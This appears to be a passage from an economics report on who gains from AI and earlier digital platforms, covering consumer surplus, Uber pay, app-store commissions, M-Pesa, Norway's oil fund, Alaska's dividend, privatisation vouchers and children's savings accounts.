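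The distribution of benefits across users is somewhat encouraging for broad access. Among people who already used AI, those with degrees did not value it clearly more than those without, nor did city dwellers value it more than rural users, and income made little difference. Frequency of use mattered most, with a typical regular user valuing the tools about $37 a month more than an infrequent one. Men valued them about $9 more than women. The largest inequality may therefore be between people who use AI habitually and those who do not.

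This surplus partly overlaps with the gains at work, because almost half of the users surveyed used AI for their jobs. A clerk who finishes her reports early and has an easier afternoon benefits in a way that payroll records don't show. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest this as a possible reason pay has not changed, since workers may accept the same wage for more pleasant work.

### Free subscriptions and restricted models

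Some governments want to widen access by giving people better tools than the free ones. OpenAI announced in February 2025 that Estonia would provide ChatGPT Edu to its secondary school students and teachers, starting with the 10th and 11th grades. A scheme like this removes the price, which is an obstacle in poorer countries and for families with several children.

Cheaper subscriptions may matter less where most people are content with free versions. Three-quarters of the American users in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey had no paid subscription, and among people who used AI equally often, subscribers valued it at only about $3 a month more than non-subscribers did. A government that paid $20 a month for everyone's subscription could therefore spend far more than most recipients would gain, unless it negotiated a large discount. The Danish results, like the low use of the free assistant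 at the University of Maryland, suggest spending some of that money on training and encouragement instead.

If a company withholds a model from general release, the public can't use it, whatever a subscription costs. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic can still use these models itself, although it plans to wait 14 days before using each new one for research on making AI more capable.

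How much people lose depends on how soon something comparable becomes available elsewhere. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. A delay of that length would hardly matter to a teacher planning lessons, but it might matter to a small software company if a competitor had early access to a model that could find faults in the company's product before the company did.

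## What earlier digital platforms gave users, workers and owners

Earlier digital platforms such as Google, Facebook and Uber are the closest precedent for broad access to AI without broad ownership. The public could still get most of the gains under that arrangement if the companies keep only a small part of their products' value.

### How much innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American businesses outside farming kept, on average, about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. In his model, an innovation lowers the cost of making something, and the innovator keeps some of the saving as extra profit until patents run out and rivals copy the idea. Customers get the rest through lower prices. From economy-wide data, Nordhaus estimated that innovators initially kept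 about 7% of the saving and that this extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year.

Suppose an innovation saves $100 every year. The innovator keeps $7 of that in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 by the tenth. At a discount rate of 9%, a dollar next year is worth about 92 cents today. All the savings together are then worth about $1,211 today, and the innovator's profits are worth about $26, or 2.2% of the total.

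Many platforms have network effects: they become more useful as more people join. A rival can copy Facebook's features but cannot bring over its users' friends, so Facebook's extra profit may start higher and last longer. In the example, an innovator who kept 25% at first and lost only 5% of that profit a year would end up with about 16% of the total.

Nordhaus's data also stop before Facebook or Uber existed. His estimate is good evidence that customers get most of the benefit from ordinary innovation, but weak evidence about any one platform. Because 2% of an enormous gain can make a few founders and early investors very rich, the estimate is more reassuring about living standards than about inequality.

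### What free services are worth to users

People highly value the free services they use. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) offered people money to give up a service, as later surveys did with AI tools. The median Facebook user wanted about $48 to go without it for a month. In some of the experiments, participants received the money only if they stayed off the service, so their answers are more reliable than hypothetical ones.

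Users valued other services far more. Church reports in *How much are search engines worth to you?* that the median user wanted $17,530 to give up search engines for a year, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps. Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018) describes the figure for search as hard to believe. That doubt is reasonable because nobody had to go a year without searching. But many people could not do their jobs without any search engine, though losing Google alone would matter much less.

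Facebook is worth less to people than search or email, but it turns a larger share of that value into profit. Boing Boing's *Facebook is worth much less to its users than search and email* (2018) attributes this to the lack of alternatives, since people who leave Facebook leave their friends behind, while dissatisfied email users can easily switch providers. Facebook's 2018 accounts show revenue of about $112 per user in the United States and Canada, and a little under half of its revenue was operating profit. The median user valued Facebook at $576 a year, so the profit was roughly 8% of the combined value to the user and the company, several times Nordhaus's average.

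These valuations assume that people know what is good for them. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues tested this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They then paid a random group of those who would accept less than $102 to do it. People who left gained about an hour a day, which they spent partly with family and friends and partly watching television alone. They knew less about the news but held less polarised political views, and they felt slightly better, by 0.09 standard deviations.

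After the four weeks, these people used Facebook less than the comparison group and wanted up to 14% less money to give it up again. Habit therefore seems to have inflated the amounts they first asked for, though they still valued Facebook at most of the original amount.

Network effects create a bigger problem for this method. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American university students about TikTok. On average, students wanted $59 to leave it for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. The first answer looks like a large consumer surplus, but the second implies that the average student would rather TikTok did not exist. A chatbot is less likely to trap people like this, because it works just as well for someone whose friends never use it. But a freelance designer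 may feel she has to use AI because her competitors do, and the amount she would want for giving it up would partly reflect her fear of losing clients to them.

### What riders gained from Uber

Uber's customers pay, so economists can estimate their surplus from how they respond to different prices. Uber's surge pricing raises fares when drivers are scarce. In 2015 its software calculated an exact multiple of the normal fare but showed customers a rounded one. A customer with a calculated multiple of 1.249 saw a price 1.2 times the normal fare, while one at 1.251 saw 1.3 times the fare under almost identical conditions. *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) used these jumps to measure how many people declined a ride because of the price alone. The data covered nearly 50 million times that someone in Chicago, Los Angeles, New York or San Francisco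 opened the app to look at UberX, the company's basic service.

In one of their illustrations, 70% of people order a ride at the normal price and 63% order when it costs 10% more. That 63% must value the ride at 10% or more above the normal price, so they gain at least that much when they pay the normal price. Repeating the comparison at higher and higher prices gives the whole surplus.

Uber riders were not very sensitive to price. They gained about $1.57 in surplus for every dollar they spent at normal fares, or $2.9 billion across four cities in 2015. That is more than six times Uber's revenue from the same rides, if it kept 25% of fares.

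Two of the researchers worked for Uber, but a larger reason for caution is that the estimate measures a short-term loss. Cohen and colleagues describe it as roughly what riders would lose if Uber broke down for a day. If Uber disappeared for good, some people would buy cars and other companies would put more taxis on the road, so the lasting loss would probably be smaller. In *Demand and Consumer Surplus in the On-demand Economy*, Lam and Liu (2017) used a model in which New Yorkers could switch between Uber, its rival Lyft, taxis and public transport. They found a gain of 72 cents per dollar, less than half as much, with the largest benefits at times and places that other transport had served badly. Even the lower figure is well above the roughly 25 cents that Uber kept.

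### What drivers gained from flexible hours

Uber also let drivers start and stop work whenever they liked, which few low-paid jobs allow. Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Flexible Work*, estimated what this freedom was worth using eight months of hourly records for 197,000 American drivers. If someone drives during an hour that pays $15 but stays at home during one that pays $25, her time must have been worth more to her in the second hour, perhaps because a child was ill. From many such choices, they worked out the lowest pay each driver would accept at different times. The driver's surplus is the amount by which actual pay exceeded that minimum.

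This surplus was about 40% of drivers' pay. For the median driver, who worked about 15 hours a week, it was roughly $154 a week. It would have been $49 if drivers had been unable to adjust their plans within the day, and $19 if they had been forced to work full taxi shifts. The median driver would have needed 54% higher pay to make up for losing the ability to adjust from hour to hour.

These drivers had chosen Uber, so they probably care about flexibility more than most workers do. The calculation also holds pay constant, but a ban on flexible driving would change pay across the whole taxi trade. One of the researchers worked for Uber, and another, a former employee, held options on its stock.

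Combining this result with the one for riders gives a rough idea of who gained from each $100 of fares.

| | Gain from $100 of UberX fares in 2015–16 |
| --- | --- |
| Riders | $72 to $157 of surplus |
| Drivers | About $30 of surplus, out of $75 in pay |
| Uber | $25 of revenue, before its costs |

Uber was losing money at the time and did not make a full-year operating profit until 2023. Its owners therefore paid for part of what riders and drivers gained, much as investors in AI companies may be doing now.

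### Drivers who turned down a better deal

*Uber versus Taxi* (Angrist, Caldwell and Hall, 2021) describes a trial in Boston that offered Uber drivers an arrangement closer to ownership. Traditional taxi drivers in most big American cities lease a permit, called a medallion, and keep all their fares, while Uber takes a percentage. The trial offered random groups of Uber drivers a "virtual lease", under which they paid a fixed sum in advance for the week and Uber reduced or dropped its percentage.

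A driver who pays $100 for a lease instead of Uber's 25% commission saves money once her fares exceed $400, and at $600 she saves $50. Drivers who took a lease kept more of each fare and, as expected, worked more hours. But many drivers who would have saved money declined the offer. Angrist and colleagues attribute this to loss aversion, since a driver who pays in advance and then has a bad week can lose money overall. For the average driver, avoiding a $200 weekly lease was worth nearly a third of her Uber earnings.

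People with low or unsteady incomes may not want to buy a larger claim on what they produce, even at a good price. This is a problem for any plan that asks workers to pay for a stake in advance, but not for plans that give them shares for free.

### When Uber changed how it set pay

In Britain, Uber used to keep a fixed percentage of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. Under this system, software sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, and the driver cannot see what the passenger paid.

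*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers. The Oxford researchers obtained the records through drivers' legal right to a copy of their own data. Uber counts a driver as working only from accepting a trip until drop-off, while a British employment tribunal ruled that time spent waiting for a trip also counts. Drivers' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation but before fuel and other vehicle costs, fell under both definitions.

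| Average hourly pay | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| With waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

Most of the loss came from waiting, as the gap between the two rows shows. Drivers were busy for about 60% of their working time before the change and 53% after it, which accounts for around four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay. Uber does not pay for waiting, so extra drivers cost it nothing and passengers get picked up sooner, but the other drivers can earn less. Chen and colleagues had already pointed out that in the United States, drivers can work whenever they want because Uber does not limit their number, which can also make their pay very low.

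Uber's average take rate, the percentage of a fare it keeps, stayed at 25%, as the company maintains, but the median rose to 29%. Uber now takes more than half of some fares and loses money on others, and it takes a larger percentage of expensive fares. Averaging the percentages can hide how much Uber keeps overall, because small and large fares count equally. If Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average take rate is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%.

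Binns and colleagues calculate that Uber's revenue per hour of driving, after paying the driver, was £8.47 from January 2020 to February 2022 and £11.70 from March 2023 to October 2024. That is a 38% increase, but British retail prices rose by more than a quarter between the midpoints of those periods. If the figures are not already adjusted for inflation, the real increase was much smaller.

Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole two years, 93 earned less per hour after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, and 21 earned at least as much. The drivers volunteered their data through a group that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most. The number of drivers and the demand for rides were also changing, and the study had no comparison group without dynamic pricing. The study is strong evidence about how Uber now divides fares, but it can't show how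 much dynamic pricing contributed to the fall in hourly pay.

### What app developers pay Apple

Developers who sell apps to iPhone owners depend on Apple much as drivers depend on Uber. Apple has charged a standard commission of 30% on sales of digital goods since it opened its App Store in 2008. In 2021 it halved the rate for developers who earn less than $1 million a year from the store. It had announced the discount three months after Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued it.

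Courts have since limited what Apple can charge. In the Epic case, a US judge ordered Apple in 2021 to let developers direct customers to cheaper ways to pay outside the app. Apple allowed this but charged a commission of up to 27% on those purchases, which left developers almost no reason to offer them. In April 2025 the judge found that Apple had violated her order and banned that commission. An appeals court upheld her finding that December but ruled that Apple could charge some commission.

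In October 2025 Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal ruled in *Kent v Apple* that Apple had abused its dominance. It took 17.5% as a fair commission for distributing apps. On a £10 app, that is £1.75, which is £1.25 less than Apple's 30% commission. The tribunal found that developers had passed about half of the excess on to customers through higher prices, so developers lost the other half themselves. Apple disputed the ruling and said it would appeal.

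### M-Pesa and poverty in Kenya

The best evidence that access alone can reduce poverty comes from M-Pesa, a service for sending money by mobile phone that the phone company Safaricom launched in Kenya in 2007. A user gives cash to an agent, often a local shopkeeper, in exchange for credit that can be sent by text message. The recipient can then exchange the credit for cash at another agent. Before M-Pesa, a worker in Nairobi who wanted to support her parents in a distant village might have had to travel there or trust a bus driver with the money.

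Cheaper transfers let families insure one another. In *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* (2014), William Jack and Tavneet Suri found that households without M-Pesa cut their consumption by about 7% after a setback such as illness or a lost job. Households with M-Pesa did not cut theirs, partly because relatives and friends sent them money.

Suri and Jack then studied the longer-term effects in *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016). They compared how households were living in 2014 in places that had gained many nearby agents between 2008 and 2010 and in places that had gained few. They estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, about 2% of Kenya's total, out of poverty and had led 185,000 women to move into business or retail work. The effects were larger for households headed by women.

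Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere dispute this in *Is Fin-tech the New Panacea for Poverty Alleviation and Local Development?* (2019). They argue that Suri and Jack ignored how often very small businesses fail and how often new ones take customers from existing ones. They also say mobile money helped put many Kenyans into debt, and object that much of the profit goes to foreign shareholders.

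The first objection is partly right. Suri and Jack measured what households consumed, so a family whose new business failed would lower their estimate. But they compared places with more and fewer agents, so they would miss losses to traders elsewhere in the country. Agents may also have opened where incomes were about to grow anyway, which would exaggerate the benefit. The 2% estimate is therefore uncertain, but the earlier result on insurance gives a plausible reason for a real effect.

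The objection about profits applies only partly to M-Pesa, because the Kenyan government owned part of Safaricom, the company that runs it. When the 2016 study came out, the government held 35% and the British company Vodafone held 40%. Some of the profit therefore returned to the public as dividends to the state, on top of the tax Safaricom paid.

M-Pesa worked on the basic phones people already had, required little skill and replaced slow, risky ways of sending money, which many families needed to do. AI tools do not automatically have these advantages, as Otis, Clarke and colleagues found when they gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser.

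### Whether platforms get worse once people depend on them

The evidence here supports a weaker version of the critics' claim that platforms treat everyone well at first and raise their charges once people have nowhere else to go. British drivers now earn less per hour, but mainly because they wait longer. Apple never raised its standard commission, but its power let it keep the same rate for more than a decade while the App Store grew enormously. A competitive market would probably have pushed the rate down. Passengers, who can take a bus or try another app, are in a better position than drivers who have borrowed money to buy a car.

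Broad ownership would have done little for the drivers. Suppose each of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers loses £1,000 a year because the company takes a larger cut. If everyone in Britain owned an equal part of Uber's British business, each person would receive about £1.50 of that £100 million, and each driver would still be almost £1,000 worse off. Drivers would recover far more if they owned a stake as drivers, which cooperatives and share awards try to arrange, or if a rival took a smaller cut.

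Like these platforms, AI companies are few and large, and other businesses build on them. A start-up that sells a legal assistant running on one company's model is in much the same position as an app developer. The AI company could raise its prices or launch its own legal assistant.

But the start-up can change suppliers more easily. It can send the same documents to a rival model and check whether the answers are as good, whereas a developer who leaves the App Store loses access to most iPhone owners. It may also be able to run an open-weight model itself. Uber's drivers had no such option, because a copy of Uber's software would not have brought them passengers. As long as open models stay close behind the best ones, they limit what anyone can charge for abilities that both have. They do less to protect a firm that needs the newest model or is locked in to one supplier.

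Individual users can also switch easily because most assistants, like email services and unlike Facebook, are useful even if nobody the user knows is on the same one. Switching could become harder if people come to rely on an assistant that remembers years of their conversations and has access to their calendar, files and bank. Rules that let users take this history to a competitor, as they can take their phone number to a new network, would then help keep access cheap.

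AI also costs more to provide than most free services. Facebook spends almost nothing to show a page to one more person, so it can serve everyone for free and earn its money from advertisers. Every chatbot answer uses computing power, and a long task by an AI agent can use a lot. Free versions therefore need limits, and a company that has been covering losses with investors' money will eventually have to charge more, sell advertising or cut its costs. Uber had to do something similar, but it could not make an hour of a driver's time much cheaper without paying the driver less. The cost of a given level of AI has been falling so fast that providers may be able to stop losing money on today's services without raising prices.

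## Public wealth funds and shares given to citizens

Uber's passengers and Google's users got services worth more than they paid, but no part of the profits. Some governments have tried to give everyone in a country a claim on profits, through a public fund or by giving each person shares. Most of those profits came from oil, mining or old state factories.

### How Norway saves its oil money

Norway's oil fund is the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world. The state gets oil revenue from a 78% tax on oil companies' profits, its stakes in many oil fields and its two-thirds share of the oil company Equinor. It first uses this revenue to cover the gap between its spending and its other income, and puts the rest into the fund. If oil brings in 700 billion kroner and the gap is 580 billion, the fund receives 120 billion. If the gap is larger than the oil revenue, the state withdraws the difference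 from the fund.

A spending rule limits the gap, over time, to what the government expects the fund to earn after inflation, so that the fund keeps its purchasing power. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026* says the assumed return was 4% in 2001 and has been 3% since the 2018 budget. The government can spend more in a recession and less in a boom. The IMF praises this flexibility but warns that rising public spending could leave Norway vulnerable.

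The government proposes to spend 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund, for 2027, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). That is roughly 108,000 kroner (about $11,600) for each of Norway's 5.6 million people, who receive it as public services and pensions rather than cash.

Most of the value of Norway's fund comes from investment returns. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026) puts the fund at 22.7 trillion kroner in June 2026. The state had paid in 5.6 trillion of that since 1996, after withdrawals, investments had earned about 15 trillion, and exchange rate changes account for the rest. Since 1998 the fund has earned 4.5% a year after inflation and costs, which doubles money in about 16 years. A new AI fund could not pay out on Norway's scale for decades unless it started with a very large stake.

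### Norway's stake in AI companies

The fund invests entirely abroad, which gives Norway some protection from the "double harm" that Athey and Scott Morton describe. A country that imports AI can recover part of what it pays foreign AI companies if it also owns their shares. In June 2026, technology companies made up 32.2% of the fund's shares, or about 23% of the whole fund. These holdings are worth roughly $100,000 per Norwegian, although not all of the companies depend on AI.

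This exposure paid off in the first half of 2026, when the fund returned 9.4%. Its technology shares returned 25% and probably produced more than half of what it earned on shares. In the third quarter the fund lost 0.5% and was worth 22 trillion kroner at the end of September, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *Norway sovereign wealth fund loses over $30 billion in 3rd quarter* (2026) reports that the fund's bonds lost 3.5% while its shares gained 0.5%, so AI did not cause the loss.

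Technology shares had swung widely earlier in 2026. The fund lost 1.9% in the first quarter, mainly because shares in large American technology companies fell, according to The Next Web (2026). DW reported that AI shares dropped sharply in June and July, though many had recovered by August. A larger shock could hit many of these companies at once. The central bank, Norges Bank (2026), told the finance ministry in a letter that many of the largest companies in the share index the fund largely follows depend on the same things, including the return on AI infrastructure, American technology regulation and access to advanced chips.

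If the fund's technology shares fell by a moderate 12% and nothing else changed, the fund would lose about 610 billion kroner, almost exactly what the government plans to spend from it in 2027. If they fell by a quarter, the fund would lose nearly 1.3 trillion kroner.

A real crash could cost far more. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* estimates what would happen to the fund's end-2025 portfolio in several imagined crises and in repeats of past ones. In the "AI correction" scenario, spending on AI fails to raise productivity, so investors expect lower profits and demand a higher return for taking risks.

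| | Shares | Bonds | Whole fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI correction (imagined) | −53% | +10% | −35% |
| World splits into rival economic blocs (imagined) | −49% | −5% | −37% |
| Repeat of the 2008–09 financial crisis | −41% | +1% | −30% |
| Repeat of the dot-com crash, September 2000 to March 2001 | −14% | +4% | −9% |
| Repeat of the dot-com crash, January to September 2002 | −21% | +7% | −13% |

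The two dot-com results look mild partly because each covers only part of a long decline. In the previous year's test, the estimated loss from an AI correction was 18%, a figure DW still quoted in August 2026. The estimate nearly doubled because the managers assumed a worse crash, given that AI investment had grown and a few companies made up more of the market.

A 35% loss would cut the fund from 22 trillion kroner to about 14.3 trillion, and 3% of that is 430 billion, well below the 608 billion planned for 2027. The fund supplies about a quarter of Norway's public spending, according to European Pensions' *Norway’s GPFG could ‘disappear’ if market collapses* (2026). If the government immediately limited what it takes from the fund to 3%, it would have to cut public spending by around 7%. The rule lets it adjust gradually instead, which works if share prices soon recover. Nicolai Tangen,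 who runs the fund, worries about a slower recovery. "A lost decade would be the ultimate test of the fund model," he said in Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*.

The fund could limit how much it holds in any company or sector. Norges Bank advised against this in its letter to the ministry. It argued that a sector limit would miss companies outside the technology sector whose share prices depend on AI, which is convincing. It also found that tighter limits on individual companies would have consistently lowered returns since 1994. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because 1994 to 2026 was an exceptionally good period for the largest American technology companies. The bank also notes in the letter that the American market was unusually concentrated in the late 1960s and around 2000, and that about a decade of weak returns followed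 each time.

The letter also raises a risk that advocates of public ownership rarely discuss. Other countries could tax, freeze or confiscate the fund's investments. More than half of its shares are in North America, so Norwegians' claim on AI profits depends on the decisions of foreign governments as well as their own.

Norway's fund voted at 6,899 shareholder meetings in the first half of 2026 and publishes how it voted. But Norges Bank Investment Management (2026) reports that shareholders' rights are weakening around the world. The fund's size can also make Norway more cautious about acting against companies whose shares help pay for its hospitals. Norway has stopped excluding further companies from the fund on ethical grounds while it reviews its rules, partly because the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the old rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some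 of the largest American technology companies.

### How Alaska calculates its dividend

Alaska's Permanent Fund, worth $83 billion in 2025 according to Fortune (2025), pays part of its income directly to residents. Since 1976 the state constitution has required at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues to go into the fund. Politicians cannot spend that money without another constitutional amendment, but they can spend what the fund earns by investing it.

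The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) sets out the legal formula for the dividend. The state takes 21% of the fund's net income over the past five years, which is about one average year's income. It divides half of that equally among eligible residents as dividends. If the fund earned $23 billion over five years, 21% would be $4.83 billion, and half of that, about $2.4 billion, would give each of 660,000 recipients about $3,660.

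People qualify for the dividend if they lived in Alaska for all of the previous year. The legislature originally wanted to pay more to long-standing residents, but the US Supreme Court struck that down, and everyone received the same $1,000 in 1982. Because the right to a dividend comes with residence, nobody can buy up other people's dividends, and children receive one too.

### What the dividend did to work and poverty

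Critics of a basic income often expect people to work less when they receive money without conditions. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). Because nearly every Alaskan got the dividend, Jones and Marinescu could not use similar Alaskans without it as a comparison group. They instead built a synthetic Alaska, a weighted average of other states chosen to resemble Alaska before 1982.

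Suppose 64% of Alaskans had jobs before the dividend, compared with 60% in one state and 68% in another. An equal mix of the two states also gives 64%. If the mix also matches Alaska's earlier ups and downs, the mix's employment rate after 1982 is a reasonable guess at what Alaska's would have been without the dividend. If both later reach 66%, the estimated effect is zero. Jones and Marinescu also repeated the calculation for other states, as if each had introduced a dividend, to see how large a gap could arise by chance.

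Jones and Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs, while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people may have cut their hours. But Alaskans also spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then needed more staff. Jones and Marinescu think this hiring made up for any people who stopped working.

This is good evidence that a modest payment to everyone need not reduce employment. It is weaker evidence about a payment large enough to live on, since the dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. The comparison with other states is also imperfect, because few of them depend so heavily on oil. The extra spending created jobs because local businesses needed people to serve their customers. If AI and robots could do that work, a dividend might raise sales without raising employment.

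The dividend has reduced poverty. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey, in *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska* (2016), estimated that it kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line each year. They subtracted the dividend from people's incomes and counted how many would then fall below the line. This assumes that people would have earned the same without it, which Jones and Marinescu's result makes more plausible. In a 2018 study of Alaska's Indigenous peoples, Berman found that the dividend had substantially reduced poverty in rural areas but that its effect was shrinking.

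### How politicians cut the dividend

Oil prices collapsed in 2014 and 2015, and Alaska, which has no income tax or state sales tax, ran short of money. In 2016 the legislature approved the full dividend under the formula, about $1.36 billion. Governor Bill Walker vetoed nearly half of that, so each resident received $1,022. One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the formula made the payment automatic. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend needs approval in each year's budget, like other spending.

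The state has not followed the formula since. Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a full dividend in all eight of his budgets, and the legislature rejected it each time, according to the Juneau Independent. The legislature approved these amounts instead, including one-off payments for energy costs.

| Year | Payment per person | Part paid as energy relief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | $1,114 | None |
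| 2022 | $3,284 | $662 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | None |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | None |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 |

Payments were higher in each election year than in the years around it. Politicians may have been trying to please voters, but oil prices also explain some of the pattern. *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (Sabbatini, 2026) reports that the extra $200 in 2026 came from unexpectedly high oil revenue during the Iran war. After inflation, the 2025 dividend was the lowest ever, worth less than a third of the original $1,000 paid in 1982.

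The Juneau Independent reports that a full dividend in 2026 would have been about $3,650 per person and cost $2.4 billion, compared with $674 million for a $1,000 dividend. The governor's plan would have left a $1.5 billion deficit and used up more than half of the state's budget reserve. A family of four received $4,800, which was $9,800 less than the formula would have given them. That shortfall is nearly a quarter of a year's income for a family earning $40,000, but about 2.5% for one earning $400,000. An income tax could have raised the same money mainly from richer people.

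Furendal suggests that dividends would be easier to defend politically than benefits, but Alaska's experience only partly supports this. The state has paid its dividend every year for 44 years, and in a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed using the fund's earnings to pay for government. But the dividend's popularity did not protect its size once it had to compete with schools and other services for funding.

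Norway has kept to its spending rule, which is not a law either, partly because it also collects high taxes from the rest of its economy. If AI replaced many workers, governments that rely on taxing wages would be in Alaska's position, and the pressure to cut an AI dividend would be greatest when people most needed it. Writing the payment formula into a constitution, as Alaska did with the protection of its fund's principal, would make the dividend harder to cut but could force deeper cuts to public services in a bad year.

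### Vouchers in Russia and the Czech Republic

After communism fell, several governments gave citizens a chance to own former state companies directly. Russia began handing out about 148 million vouchers in October 1992. Every citizen, including children, was entitled to one, with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange a voucher for shares at an auction, put it into an investment fund or sell it to anyone.

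Many Russians sold their vouchers quickly, because prices rose about 26-fold in 1992 and families needed cash, and because few people could judge what a share in a factory was worth. At times in 1993 a voucher sold for less than $10. Hundreds of voucher funds collected about a third of all vouchers, and many of the funds later disappeared or became worthless. People who exchanged their vouchers for shares in a company such as Gazprom, the state gas producer, and kept the shares could do far better.

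The vouchers gave citizens a claim on only part of the economy, though. At most companies, managers and workers could buy a majority of the shares on easy terms before the public auctions, and managers often gained control of the workers' shares afterwards. The government sold some of the most valuable oil and metal companies separately in 1995, in rigged auctions that made a few bankers very rich. A ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped insiders from gaining these shares or prevented the rigged auctions.

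The Czech programme put more limits on what people could sell. From 1992, every adult could pay 1,035 korunas, about a week's wage, for a book of vouchers worth 1,000 points. They could bid the points for shares or hand them to an investment fund, but could not sell them. About 6 million people took part in each of two rounds.

Most people did not know which companies to choose, so in the first round they gave more than 70% of their points to funds. The best-known fund promoter, Viktor Kožený, promised people at least ten times what they had paid for their vouchers. More than 800,000 people gave their points to his funds, which he had named after Harvard University although they had no connection with it. He later moved to the Bahamas, and a Czech court convicted him of fraud in his absence.

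Czechs called the looting of companies "tunnelling". Suppose a fund manager controls a factory that makes goods worth 100 million korunas a year. He has the factory sell them for 60 million to a company he owns, which resells them at full price. He gains 40 million a year. The shareholders still own the same number of shares, but the factory now makes a loss.

*Coase Versus the Coasians* (2001), by Edward Glaeser, Simon Johnson and Andrei Shleifer, compares the Czech Republic with Poland, which had stricter rules for share markets and a regulator that enforced them. New companies joined the Polish stock market, while hundreds left the Czech one. The two countries differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that regulation made the difference, but it is consistent with how Czech shareholders lost their money.

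### Mongolia's coal shares

In 2011 Mongolia's government gave citizens shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state company with rights to one of the world's largest coal deposits. Each person was to get 1,072 shares, and the company planned to list on foreign stock markets so that people could trade them.

The listing was repeatedly delayed, so most people could not sell their shares. Politicians still used the company to give people cash before elections. Chalco, a Chinese buyer, paid the company several hundred million dollars in advance for coal, and much of that money went to cash payments to the public. Before the 2012 election, older and disabled people could also exchange their shares for a million tögrögs, about $750 at the time.

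Those who kept their shares waited nearly a decade for a first dividend of about 96,000 tögrögs, or $34. In December 2022 thousands of people protested in the capital over claims that officials had been stealing coal bound for China. Mongolians may have had more reason to be angry because they owned part of the company, but they did not have enough information or control to prevent the losses.

### Whether a ban on selling would help

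Growiec and colleagues say that universal basic capital would stop reducing inequality if people could sell their shares. Russia's experience partly supports this claim. People there sold their shares when they were poor and prices were low, so the buyers got most of any later gain. A ban on sales would at least have kept some of the shares in their hands.

But keeping a share does people little good if managers can strip the company's assets. Czechs lost money even though they could not sell their points, and Mongolians lost money partly because they could not sell their shares in a badly run company. A ban on selling also stops people from spreading their risk. Someone who held only AI shares and could never exchange them would do very badly in the crash that Norway's fund managers imagined.

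Citizens' shares would probably be safer in a broad, low-cost fund that can trade shares itself but doesn't let citizens sell or borrow against their stakes. Alaska already does something close to this. One-off schemes leave out anyone who comes later, even if they ban selling. A Czech who was 17 in 1992, for example, got no vouchers in the first round. Alaska avoids this problem because a baby born there today can soon receive the same dividend as everyone else.

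### Accounts for children

Britain gave capital to about 6.3 million children born between September 2002 and January 2011 through Child Trust Funds. The government put in £250 for most children and £500 for those in poorer families, and relatives could add more. Nobody could withdraw the money before the child turned 18.

A new government ended the scheme in 2010 and 2011 to save money. Children who already had accounts kept them, and those born later got nothing. As in Alaska, politicians found it easier to stop new payments than to take back assets.

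By 2024, about 671,000 people aged 18 to 22 had not claimed their accounts, which were worth £2,212 on average and nearly £1.5 billion in total, according to the tax authority. The government had opened accounts itself when parents failed to do so within a year, so that children would not miss out, but some families never knew the account existed or lost track of it. Banning withdrawals until age 18 kept the money invested but also made the accounts easier to forget. A government that knows someone's age and address could pay the money out without waiting for a claim.

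The United States created a version called Trump Accounts under a law passed in July 2025. The government contributes $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. Since July 2026, families and others have been able to add up to $5,000 a year for any child under 18. The money must go into funds that follow a broad index of American shares and charge no more than 0.1% a year. From age 18, the account works much like a retirement account, with tax penalties for many early withdrawals.

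Low fees matter over 18 years. If shares return 7% a year, $1,000 grows to about $3,320 with an annual fee of 0.1%, but only about $2,620 with the 1.5% that many Child Trust Funds charged.

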